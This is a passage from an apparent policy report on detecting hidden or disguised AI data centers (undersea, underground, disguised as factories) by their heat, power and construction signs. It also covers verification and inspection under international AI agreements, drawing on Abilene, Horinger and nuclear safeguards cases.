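Ordinary cameras cannot detect capsules 35 metres down, and radar does not penetrate seawater, but sound travels farther through it. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same hum. A single wind turbine may be louder than the highest estimate for the cluster, so a wind farm could mask it.

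Building the cluster would be more conspicuous than running it. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a cluster would need. These ships broadcast their positions by transponder, and radar satellites could still detect a ship whose crew turned the transponder off. Unless the power came from offshore wind, the cable would also need a substation or power line that ended at the coast without an obvious customer.

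Shipyards are a less certain sign, because manufacturers of industrial tanks could probably build suitable capsules too. The water pressure at 35 metres is only about 3.5 atmospheres higher than at the surface, much less than a submarine has to withstand, and capsules filled with liquid at the same pressure as the sea need even less strength. Teague and colleagues, however, treat the 14 to 17 countries that can build full-size submarines as a bottleneck for making the capsules.

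A government could also lay the cable before an agreement took effect, or during the construction of a wind farm. The wind farm would give the ships an innocent reason to be there, and later visits could pass for turbine maintenance.

Repairs might reveal the cluster after that. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can reseat a loose connector or clean an optical fiber, but a ship would have to raise the whole capsule to do the same work at sea.

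But some interruptions don't need a technician, because software can restart a run or move the work to spare servers. If a quarter of Meta's interruptions had each permanently disabled one eight-chip server, 5% of the servers would have been lost in 54 days, or about 17% in six months. An operator that installed that many spares could finish a long training run before sending a ship.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to use than the seabed. Trucks could deliver the equipment in normal shipments, and technicians could reach it every day.

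## Underground and disguised sites

An overhead camera cannot photograph servers inside a mine, and an analyst may not recognise a data center in an ordinary factory building. The servers' heat still has to reach the air or water outside, so an observer can look for where it comes out and for the site's power supply.

### How much heat rock can absorb

A tunnel's walls absorb a lot of heat at first. But the rock nearest the tunnel soon warms up, and heat then has to cross a thicker and thicker warm layer to reach cold rock. For a flat wall, the rate is:

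Heat absorbed per m² = k × ΔT / √(π × α × t)

ΔT is how much warmer the tunnel is than undisturbed rock, and t is the time in seconds since the tunnel warmed up. For granite, the conductivity k is about 2.7 watts per metre per degree, and the diffusivity α, which measures how fast warmth spreads, is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. The table assumes a tunnel 20 °C warmer than the rock.

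| Time since the tunnel warmed up | Heat absorbed per m² of wall | Wall needed to absorb 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95 W | 1.1 km² |
| 30 days | 17 W | 5.8 km² |
| 1 year | 5 W | 20 km² |
| 10 years | 1.6 W | 64 km² |

A tunnel 10 metres in diameter has about 31 square metres of wall per metre of length, so 20 square kilometres of wall would take about 640 kilometres of tunnel. The rock around a single narrow tunnel absorbs up to twice as much heat per square metre as a flat wall, because the heat spreads in all directions, but the tunnel would still need to be more than 300 kilometres long. Water stores heat better than rock, but a flooded chamber of a million cubic metres absorbing 100 MW would still warm by 20 °C in less than ten days.

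Hardly any heat reaches the surface through the rock. With 50 metres of granite overhead, the same 20 °C difference would take decades to drive a steady flow of about 1 watt through each square metre, and this would warm the ground above by only about 0.1 °C. A thermal image of the hillside would therefore not reveal the halls inside, so the observer has to look for the places where the heat is let out.

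### Vents, pipes and outfalls

| Way out | Size needed for 100 MW | What an observer can look for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air shafts | 8,300 m³ of air a second if it warms by 10 °C, or 830 m² of opening at 10 m/s | Grilles, fan houses, fog or melted snow in winter | Working mines also have shafts |
| Pipe to a river, lake or sea | 2.4 m³ of water a second if it warms by 10 °C, in a pipe about 1.2 m wide | Intake, outfall, warm or ice-free water | The outfall may be deep underwater |
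| Cooling towers | Up to 3,550 m³ of evaporated water a day | Towers, white plume, water supply | The towers may seem to belong to another plant |
| District heating | The average demand of about 58,000 homes | Heat pumps, pumping stations, pipe trenches | Buried pipes look alike whatever heats the water |

A large working mine might move several hundred to a thousand cubic metres of air a second. Ventilating a 10 MW site would take 830 cubic metres a second, which is within that range, but a 100 MW site would need far more air than a mine. In either case a thermal camera would record the warm grille and the surrounding rock, not the air.

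Hillsides also produce false heat signals. *Eyes on U* (Liu, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019), a study of satellite monitoring of uranium mines, shows a steep south-facing slope near Fuzhou, China, that had heated up much faster than the land around it. An analyst can avoid most of this error by comparing a suspected vent with bare ground on the same slope, preferably before dawn.

### Underground data centers in Norway and China

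Several companies run and advertise underground data centers. The usual reasons for putting them underground are physical security and steady temperatures, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*.

The Lefdal Mine data center opened in 2017 in a former mine on Norway's west coast. It has 120,000 square metres of floor space in 75 underground halls and could reach 200 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*. If its walls, floors and ceilings totalled 400,000 square metres, the rock would be absorbing about 2 MW after a year, or 1% of the heat at full capacity.

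The rest goes into the sea. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* describes pumps that bring in fjord water at 8 °C to cool the servers through heat exchangers. According to BeBeez, one 80 MW level has 12 exchangers of 7.5 MW each, or 90 MW in all. If the seawater warmed by 10 °C, they would need about 2.2 cubic metres of it a second. The ratio of cooling to capacity is 1.13, close to what an analyst would expect at a surface site, but the exchangers are inside the mountain, where satellite images cannot show them.

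When the operator raised the available power from 20 to 80 MW, it put the transformers deep in the mountain too, in separate halls, to protect them from intruders and drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. The site connects to the regional network at 132 kV. By the formula for power lines, one circuit at that voltage could carry about 217 MW, so the line would look the same whether the mine was nearly empty or full. When an investment fund bought a majority stake in 2020, only 10 MW of the potential 200 MW was in operation, according to Computer Weekly. An observer who did not know about Lefdal would have to rely on the entrance, the road, the power line and any visible part of the seawater system.

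Tencent's Qixing data center in Guizhou, southwest China, is only partly underground. It covers about 470,000 square metres, of which a little over 30,000 are in five tunnels, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). The site can hold 300,000 servers, one in six of them in the tunnels. Vegetation covers the hill, and from a distance the site looks like a natural landscape.

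The entrances are easier to spot. South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* describes five openings, each about 15 metres high, with large red metal gates on one side of the hill. A vertical gate might not be visible in an image taken from directly overhead, but an oblique image could show it. Shine's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that the data center needs no staff for day-to-day operation, so cars would be a poor clue to activity.

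If each of the 50,000 servers in the tunnels draws about 0.28 kilowatts, as in Microsoft's second Natick capsule, together they give off a modest 14 MW of heat. Removing it takes about 1,200 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 10 °C. That much air could pass through a single opening 15 metres high and wide at about 5 metres a second. AI servers in the same space would draw far more power and need much larger air passages or a water supply.

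### Excavated rock, roads and power lines

New tunnels produce a lot of broken rock. At Lefdal's planned density of about 1.7 kilowatts per square metre, a 100 MW site needs 60,000 square metres of floor. If the halls are 8 metres high, builders must remove 480,000 cubic metres of solid rock, which takes up about 720,000 cubic metres once broken. Piled 10 metres deep, it would cover 7.2 hectares, or 720 Sentinel-2 pixels. Trucks carrying 15 cubic metres each would need 48,000 trips to remove it, or about 66 a day for two years.

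AI racks need less space than the servers Lefdal was designed for. If the halls took up a tenth of the floor area, the rock pile would still cover 72 pixels. But builders can use crushed rock in roads and embankments, so the lack of a pile doesn't rule out excavation.

A disused mine already has underground halls that could house a data center, and its old waste piles are not evidence of a new use. Liu and colleagues note that even underground mines have waste piles and processing equipment near their entrances, so fresh rock at a working mine is not suspicious in itself. Observers can look for changes that mining does not explain, such as a new power line to a mine that has stopped producing ore. According to Liu and colleagues, main roads and regular truck traffic can also show that a site is important even if it otherwise looks inactive.

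The last stretch of the power line may be underground. Pabian (2015) describes several such cases in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a report for the European Commission. At Tarmiya, where Iraq built a uranium enrichment plant in a large date palm grove, the high-voltage connections ran underground for more than 1.5 kilometres. An overhead line that stops in open country is still a useful lead, because the area within 1.5 kilometres of its end is only about 7 square kilometres.

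A site with its own power plant needs no power line, but it releases much more heat. A gas plant that turns 38% of its fuel energy into electricity gives off about 160 MW of heat for every 100 MW of electricity it generates, and the servers then turn that electricity into heat as well. The plant also needs exhaust stacks and a supply of fuel.

### Detecting tunnels from the ground

Instruments on the ground can sometimes detect a tunnel directly, because removing rock slightly weakens gravity above the tunnel. For a long tunnel 10 metres in diameter at a depth of 50 metres, the reduction is about 6 parts in 100 million, which a good field gravimeter can measure. At 250 metres it is about 1 part in 100 million, and natural differences in rock density can easily hide it. The method also requires access to the site, because the surveyor has to carry the instrument across the hill.

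Seismic sensors are most useful during construction, when they can record blasting and drilling from farther away than the much weaker vibrations of fans and pumps. *Seismic Monitoring of Underground Vibration*, by Cunningham, Marcillo and Maceira, compares surface sensors with an underground fiber-optic cable that records vibrations along its length. The work was meant to protect underground repositories from intrusion. Inspectors can install equipment at those sites in advance, but someone monitoring an uncooperative country could not.

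In *Indirect Measurement of Underground Facility Expansion/Extent*, Champion, Dahlke and colleagues studied a case closer to a hidden data center, in which the analyst has no direct access. They combined surface maps from before and after excavation with seismic data and traceroutes, which record the path data takes through a network. If the builders have left the excavated rock nearby, the surface maps can give its volume, and so an upper limit on the size of the new halls.

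These methods are not routinely used to search a country. The U.S. Army evaluated geophysical methods of finding tunnels as early as 1982, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures* describes current detection of secret underground structures as relying on "random tips and human intelligence".

### Buried and camouflaged nuclear plants

Governments have been hiding nuclear plants from aircraft and satellites for decades, and their rivals have been looking for the same signs that data centers leave. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, an American analyst recalls arguing that good photographs of a Soviet uranium or plutonium plant would provide information on its electricity and cooling water use.

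The Soviet Union built one plutonium complex, Krasnoyarsk-26, inside a mountain by the Yenisei River. Its three reactors and chemical plant are 250 to 300 metres underground, according to Bellona (2001), a Norwegian environmental group. American intelligence still found it, and Pabian quotes an assessment that by 1965 the United States had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced material for nuclear weapons.

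The mountain hid the reactors but not the town, which had about 90,000 people by the time of Bellona's report. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), a once-secret American report, covers the site's residential and industrial area. According to Bellona, two of the reactors discharged cooling water straight into the river until 1992. Kudrik (2000) reported that the third was hard to close because it supplied the town with heat and electricity.

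Besides images, the CIA had information from a person who had worked at the construction site, according to a declassified report released by the National Security Archive. A data center would be harder to find than Krasnoyarsk-26, since a plutonium reactor the size of the one there releases more than 1,000 MW of heat and a data center doesn't need its own town.

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, escaped public notice for years. Syria built it largely below ground, buried the utility connections and kept visible security to a minimum. A false façade made the part above ground look like one of the Byzantine fortresses along that stretch of the river. An air strike destroyed the building in 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA judged that it had very likely been a reactor.

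Analysts later dated the start of construction to about July 2001 from archived satellite images with pixels 80 to 250 metres wide. Evidence of construction had been available for six years, but nobody outside a few governments had a reason to look at that valley. Archived images could also help date a suspected data center. The last image without a building and the first with one set limits on when construction began, and images taken before the roof or façade was added may show what it now covers.

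Iran gave its underground enrichment plant at Natanz a cover story about fighting desertification. The substation looked like a workshop, and a fake warehouse hid the vehicle entrance. Analysts still identified and described the plant in 2002. Pabian also describes South Africa's nuclear weapons assembly plant, which stood inside a military vehicle test track, where a fence and guards would have seemed normal.

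Tips about buried sites can be wrong. In 2015 an Iranian dissident group alleged that there was a secret enrichment plant under northeastern Tehran. The researcher Jeffrey Lewis found a GPS track on a public map from a European technician who had visited the building. After contacting him, Lewis concluded that the building was probably used to process security badges. A blogger then showed that a photograph supposedly taken inside the underground plant was a cropped picture of an above-ground room from a company brochure. A round concrete foundation near Shiraz that looked like the base of a reactor turned out to belong to a 30-storey hotel.

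### Data centers disguised as factories

A disguised data center has to look like something that plausibly uses as much power. A refrigerated warehouse might draw a few megawatts at most, too little to explain a 100 MW connection. An aluminium smelter could easily draw 100 MW, but it would also have to handle a lot of material. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh of electricity and 2 tonnes of alumina, so a 100 MW smelter would turn about 340 tonnes of alumina into 170 tonnes of aluminium a day. That is about 14 truckloads in and 7 out. A site with no such truck or rail traffic is not smelting much aluminium.

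This check is less useful for factories with light products, such as chip plants. Koopmanschap and Barten list chip plants, smelters, paper mills and chemical works among the businesses that draw steady power around the clock, so a steady load would not identify a data center. Measuring the load also requires the electricity company's cooperation, which an observer is unlikely to get if the government is hiding the site.

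North Korea's uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon shows how cooling equipment can reveal activity in a plain industrial building. A Landsat thermal image from September 2014 showed a warm spot at the plant's northwest corner. Analysts checked sharper images of that corner and found two banks of three small cooling units. An image from January 2014 showed white patches beside both banks, probably water vapor that froze as it left the units, which suggested that both banks were already running.

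The warm spot measured 60 by 60 metres, smaller than one of Landsat's 100-metre thermal pixels. The sensor could not locate it that precisely, so its match with the cooling units may be partly due to chance. The sharper images are better evidence. The analysts also knew from an American scientist's 2010 visit that the building contained about 2,000 centrifuges, so they did not have to work out its purpose from the images.

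### Sites next to other sources of heat

A data center beside a power station or steel mill is harder to find by its heat. A nuclear plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity releases roughly 2,000 MW of heat, so 100 MW from a data center would increase the discharge by about 5%. If the plant warmed the water at its outfall by 4 °C, the data center would add about 0.2 °C, far less than the errors reported for Landsat measurements at Yongbyon.

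Electricity and fuel records would be more informative. If the power station generated 1,000 MW but sent only 900 MW to the grid, its own use would explain only part of the missing 100 MW, because power stations use just a few percent of what they generate. At a coal plant, an analyst could estimate generation from fuel deliveries. From above, the best evidence would be a new building with its own cooling equipment, or a cable trench between it and the power station.

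Selling heat to a district heating network can also make it less visible. If a home uses 15,000 kWh of heat a year, 58,000 homes would use an average of 100 MW. But in summer, homes need heat mostly for hot water. If demand falls to a fifth of the yearly average, the homes use only 20 MW, and a site producing 100 MW has to release the other 80 MW through cooling towers, dry coolers or a river. Summer is therefore the best time to look for the site's other heat outlets.

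A heating network usually needs hotter water than a data center produces, so the site may also have large heat pumps. The network's own boilers may burn less fuel than before, even though it serves the same number of customers. Claims about reusing heat need checking. Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter*, a promotional page, claims that "all heated water is reused", which could mean that someone uses the heat or only that the same water recirculates.

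Hidden servers could also be inside a declared data center, where the owner has a ready explanation for the fans and the substation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking data centers for secret rooms by adapting the way nuclear inspectors check that a plant matches its declared design. Satellite images can help by showing whether the cooling equipment is much larger than the declared servers need. But since owners install spare units and estimates are often wrong by up to 40%, a hidden room with a tenth of the site's capacity would not stand out.

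### Covers, decoys and satellite schedules

A roof over the cooling equipment hides the fans from above, but air must still get in and out. If the air leaves at 3 metres a second, a 100 MW site needs about 2,800 square metres of openings for the warm air and a similar area for the cool air coming in. A gap 7 metres high around all four sides of a roof 100 metres square would be enough for only the outgoing or the incoming air. An oblique photograph could show gaps of this size.

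The vegetation index used to find cleared land can also distinguish green paint from leaves, because most paint reflects little near-infrared light. It would not help at Qixing, where the vegetation is real. Clouds can also hide a site. China put much of its second generation of nuclear weapons plants in or around the Sichuan basin, where low clouds usually block the view, but radar satellites can now follow construction there.

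A decoy data center could waste inspectors' time. An empty building with a row of chillers might look convincing in an ordinary photograph, but its chillers and transformers would stay cool at night. The owner would also have to produce heat to imitate a working site. Running 100 MW of electric heaters for a year would use 876,000 MWh and cost about $53 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Heating the decoy for only a few nights would cost much less, so a single thermal image is weak evidence that a site is real.

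Operators can time some activity to avoid satellites. Pabian cites a 2006 article in a Chinese military journal that recommended learning when satellites take pictures. Timing works best for brief events, such as a delivery. It cannot hide a pile of rock, a new road, or the operation of a data center that runs all day.

An owner could pause the servers for a scheduled satellite pass, but the oil in the transformers would take hours to cool. Satellites that take images on order are also harder to predict than Landsat. In spring 2014, two commercial satellites photographed North Korea's nuclear test site 59 minutes apart. Analysts compared the images and concluded that a group of dark vehicles had probably moved from one tunnel entrance to another about a kilometre away. If a suspected data center looked idle in every scheduled image but busy in those taken at irregular times, the difference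 would be evidence of concealment.

### How well disguise works

Teague and colleagues consider disguising a data center as ordinary industry the easiest way to hide it among the options they compare. They rate using a mine as harder and building on the seabed as much harder. At a disguised site, workers attract no attention and construction looks like any other building project. They say that sites on land may be easier to detect once built than those underwater, but expect the difficulty of building underwater in secret to outweigh this.

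The argument about construction is convincing, since there are far fewer cable-laying ships than industrial builders. But the ranking is a judgement, because the study's detection calculations cover only underwater sites, and it depends heavily on the size of the site. At the 150 to 200 MW that Teague and colleagues expect for 100,000 H100-equivalents, a disguised factory would be among the largest electricity users in most regions. It would also need more than a hundred chillers with 24 fans each, if the air passing through them warmed by 10 °C. With the chips expected in mid-2028, the same computing capacity might need only 20 MW and 14 chillers, which would be unremarkable at many factories.

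Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot be ruled out. They assume that nobody is trying to hide the site when they set the threshold for reliable detection at 10 MW, and they warn that the effect of active concealment is very uncertain.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring data centers but expect tracking AI chips through their supply chain to be more reliable. One reason is that a training run could be split across many data centers, none of which would need to be large. Chip tracking does not depend on recognising a building, but it may miss chips that an owner acquired before tracking began.

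## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to inspect

An observer who suspects a building usually has several weak clues, such as a row of generators, a substation and a bank of fans. How much they prove together depends on how often ordinary buildings have the same combination. Bayes' rule gives the calculation for each clue:

New odds = old odds × (share of data centers with the clue / share of other buildings with it)

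In the earlier example of an automated search, a little under 1% of the flagged buildings were hidden data centers. Suppose 90% of data centers have a row of generators, compared with 5% of the other flagged buildings. Finding such a row multiplies the odds that a building is a data center by 18 and raises the probability to about 15%. If 80% of data centers and 20% of the other buildings have a substation, finding one as well raises the probability to about 41%.

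The second step assumes that factories with generators are no more likely than other factories to have a substation. If 60% of them have one, finding a substation raises the probability to only 19%. Estimates of capacity are also not independent when they share a source or an assumption.

### Six estimates at Abilene

Epoch AI compared six estimates for Stargate Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building's IT power at 103 MW, which the developer, Crusoe, had reported.

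| Evidence | What it indicates | What it shares with other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by Crusoe and Oracle | Power planned or delivered | Probably a single design figure |
| Substations | Maximum supply from the grid | Builders sized them for the same plan |
| Air permit and gas turbines | Planned and installed generation on site | The same plan, which may have changed |
| Cooling equipment | Installed cooling capacity | The assumed peak PUE |
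| Number of chips | IT power of the servers | The assumed peak PUE, and Crusoe as a source |

Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. That is exactly six times Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building, so it is probably not a second measurement of their power. The statement is still good evidence of how many buildings were ready.

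The substations have capacities of 200 MW and 1 GW, or 150 MW for each of the eight buildings. This is very close to 147 MW, but a developer planning eight such buildings would order substations to match, so the agreement confirms only that the builders followed the plan.

Counting chillers and counting chips are more independent, because an error in one count doesn't affect the other. However, both methods give IT power, which the analyst has to multiply by the same peak PUE to get total facility power. For example, 103 MW of IT power becomes 124 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 144 MW at 1.4. An error in the assumed PUE therefore shifts both estimates in the same direction.

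A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter:

Equivalent number of independent estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of estimates and r is the average correlation between their errors. Six estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as 1.7 independent ones. If each estimate had an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the average of six independent estimates would have the same chance of being within a factor of 1.15. With a correlation of 0.5, that factor would be 1.29.

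Epoch AI considered the 200 MW substation at Abilene sufficient for the first two buildings, but at their peak the buildings would need 147 MW each, or 294 MW together. The five gas turbines already in place may have covered the difference, or the buildings may have been drawing less than their peak.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Public records are scarcer for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity mainly from commercial satellite images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye left this zone out because AI servers need much denser cooling. Four apparently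 complete buildings in the other zones had dense cooling. Using the model, Cottier and Bye estimated their combined IT power at 286 MW.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the same four buildings at 216 MW rather than 286 MW because it adjusts for a reported figure that about 76% of rack space in the wider district is occupied. Multiplying 286 MW by 0.76 gives 217 MW. Images can't confirm that Huawei's buildings match the district's average. For the three buildings judged to be running, the IT power is 170 MW with this adjustment and about 224 MW without it.

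The images provided information that floor area could not. One building has an estimated 83 MW, while the other three have 42 to 46 MW each, although all four shells look almost the same.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press report on the study, gives two cross-checks, 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. The 286 MW estimate lies between them. If 304 MW is the total supply, it would support about 253 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Both checks help assess the power estimate but provide no information about the chips.

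Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month gap between sale and use. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were operating, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimated 910Cs would be about 11% of all those sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible, but many other estimates would be too.

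Knowing who owned the chips made a large difference to the estimate. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Horinger has about 480. An analyst who applied Abilene's ratio to Horinger's 170 MW would get 210,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the interval.

Whether the result is precise enough depends on the question. Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with xAI's Colossus 2, which has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Across the whole interval, Horinger would have about 3 to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, so it is safe to conclude that Horinger is much smaller. But an inspector enforcing a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents could not tell from this estimate whether Horinger complied.

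### Four judgements

An analyst can be confident that a data center exists and still know little about what it is doing. The four judgements below need different evidence.

| Judgement | Best evidence from outside | Confidence it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| A data center exists | Cooling equipment, generators and a substation in the same sharp image | High for a large site of a familiar design, low for a small or disguised one |
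| It has a given capacity | Estimates from cooling, power supply and chips | Moderate for power, low for computing if the chip type is unknown |
| It is running | Moving fans, vapor or warm transformers in repeated images | High that some equipment is working, low for how many servers are in use |
| It runs a particular workload | Statements by the owner or its customers | Very low without access to the site |

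A data center building can look finished before it is running. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026, though they had fewer parked cars than the first two buildings. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matches only the first two. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May. An analyst who relied on the finished exteriors would have doubled their estimate of the site's working capacity two months too early.

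The start dates of the last two buildings are less certain. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had needed seven months from that stage and allowed Building 8 the same, which gave a start in early November. But in the same timeline Building 3 started on 23 May, almost eight months after the September image, which would move Building 8 to mid-November. A quarter of Abilene's stated 824 MW depends on this comparison.

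At Horinger, Epoch AI judged the first building operational in June 2025 because several tower fans showed the colored fringes of moving blades. In March 2026 the same building had vapor above its towers, while another had a crane overhead and no vapor. The fourth building's estimated start in December 2026 is based on a local government notice of completion, plus three months to install servers.

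### Why heat does not identify the workload

A chip that draws 1,000 watts releases 1,000 watts of heat whether it is training an AI model, answering users' questions or running a weather forecast. Bitcoin miners use different chips but remove the heat with similar fans, as at the mine in Rockdale. Some philosophers think software could one day be conscious. If such digital minds existed, a satellite could not count them or distinguish them from other programs that used the same power.

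Images can sometimes narrow down what a data center is used for. For example, the sparse cooling in Horinger's north zone makes AI servers there unlikely. But dense cooling would suit both training a model and running a finished one, and an owner can switch the same chips between the two without changing anything outdoors.

Large training runs draw power in a distinctive rhythm because thousands of chips work in step and pause together to exchange results. A fast electricity meter could record these swings, but the cooling system smooths them out. If the load fell by 50 MW for ten seconds, a cooling loop holding a million litres of water would change temperature by only about 0.12 °C, and a thermal satellite, which records a moment at a time, would miss the change.

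For this reason, analysts learn about workloads mostly from documents. Cottier and Bye concluded from Huawei's descriptions of its servers that much of the Horinger campus was for AI. For another site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* cites the operator's statement that the site serves large language models, and says only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's. But an owner with something to hide could publish a false description.

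### Prompting inspections and checking declarations

Proposals for verifying AI agreements combine images with other methods, such as the chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart favored in 2024. To check what the chips are doing, the 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on security features in the chips, attached monitoring devices, and people, including whistleblowers. Images are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors and judging whether an owner's declaration is plausible.

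Suppose 1,000 owners honestly declare their IT power and an analyst estimates each site from its cooling equipment. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4, the threshold for an inspection has a large effect:

| Inspect if the estimate exceeds the declaration by | Honest sites inspected, out of 1,000 | Chance of inspecting a site with 50% more power than declared |
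|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | About 61 | 50% |
| A factor of 2 | About 4 | 14% |

Setting a low threshold for inspection means visiting many honest owners, but raising it too far would miss most of the violations. Checking permits or thermal images before anyone travels could reduce false alarms. Inspecting a few sites at random would also deter owners who had learned to stay below the threshold.

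For undeclared sites, the inspectors should consider both how likely a site is to be a data center and how much computing it might hold. A building with a 20% chance of being a 100 MW site has an expected capacity of 20 MW, while one with a 60% chance of being a 10 MW site has an expected capacity of only 6 MW. The inspectors should therefore visit the possible 100 MW site first, even though it is less likely to be a data center.

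An inspection can settle questions that an image leaves open. Inspectors could count the racks, read serial numbers and compare electricity bills with the declared use. The owner would struggle to remove hundreds of racks in a day without a conspicuous line of trucks, but could delete records of past workloads in minutes.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses images this way. States declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations. Since the early 2000s, the agency's analysts have regularly bought commercial satellite images to compare with declarations, plan visits and look for undeclared activity. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider powers, a state also describes every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to see a place at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two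 hours' notice if they are already on the site.

In early 1993, the IAEA showed its board American satellite images of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. Its inspectors' chemical samples had already contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The samples and images were independent evidence, and together made a strong case for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Good evidence can justify a request for access, but an AI agreement would also need to specify what happens when a state refuses.

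The number of sites would be manageable by nuclear standards. The IAEA applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, close to the highest estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the number of data centers above 10 MW. But the evidence inside a data center is less durable, because a server leaves no trace of what it computed comparable to the microscopic uranium particles that can stay in a nuclear facility for years after the equipment is gone.

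### The rule against interference

Arms-control treaties also protect observation from a distance. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, a term that covers spy satellites. They also agreed not to impede verification by deliberate concealment. Later missile treaties repeated these rules.

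A similar rule for data centers could prohibit blinding a satellite with a laser, putting false façades on buildings or covering chillers to hide them. The rule would be harder to apply to ordinary design choices. The 1972 treaty did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, and companies have normal reasons to put transformers indoors or servers in a mine. An AI agreement would have to define concealment carefully or have owners declare anything hidden under a roof.

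The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty went further by letting either side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of launcher shelters at certain missile bases and display the missiles outside within six hours. A computing equivalent might be a shutdown on request. If the owner turned off a declared hall while a thermal satellite imaged the site, chillers that stayed warm could indicate undeclared servers. The shutdown would have to last several hours because transformers cool slowly.

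Leaving the equipment idle would be expensive for the owner. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $2.6 billion for 100 MW. If the equipment loses its value over five years, six idle hours cost about $360,000, far more than the price of the image.

### Cost and access to images

Observing data centers costs little compared with building them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the organisation's database covered 86 sites in September 2026. One sharp image of each site every week would add up to 4,472 images a year and cost about $0.9 million to $8.9 million, at $200 to $2,000 an image. Abilene alone has an estimated capital cost of $31.2 billion. One analyst spending half an hour on each image would need a little over a year of full-time work. Epoch AI uses far fewer images. Its entries list seven high-resolution images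 of Horinger and five of Abilene.

Access may be a bigger obstacle than price. A few companies in a few countries own the sharpest commercial satellites, and the governments of those countries can restrict sales or put their own orders first. In March 2025, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government program. A verification body that depended on a single supplier could lose access to images during a political dispute, which is when it would need them most. Contracts with suppliers in several countries would reduce this risk.

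At the United Nations in 1978, France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency, partly so that verification would not depend on the superpowers. Governments never created it. Such an agency would now be easier to start, because it could buy most of its images instead of launching satellites.

### Objections to constant observation

Satellites that photograph data centers also photograph the homes around them. At a pixel size of 30 centimeters, a person seen from above covers only a pixel or two, too few to recognize a face. Frequent imaging can still be intrusive. Baltimore's police hired aircraft that recorded most of the city for many hours a day, showing each person as a dot. In 2021 a federal appeals court found the program unconstitutional because it let the police reconstruct people's movements. A weekly image of a data center would not allow this, but a drone hovering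 nearby all day might. Verification rules could limit each image to the site, ban the tracking of individuals and require analysts to delete pictures of neighboring homes.

American courts have given industrial sites less protection than homes. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental regulators to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. It suggested that they might need a warrant to use more sophisticated equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellite technology, but anyone can now buy satellite images. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the court required police to get a warrant before pointing a thermal camera at a house. That decision relied heavily on the privacy of the home, so it probably does little to protect data centers. Both rulings apply only to the government, not to private groups.

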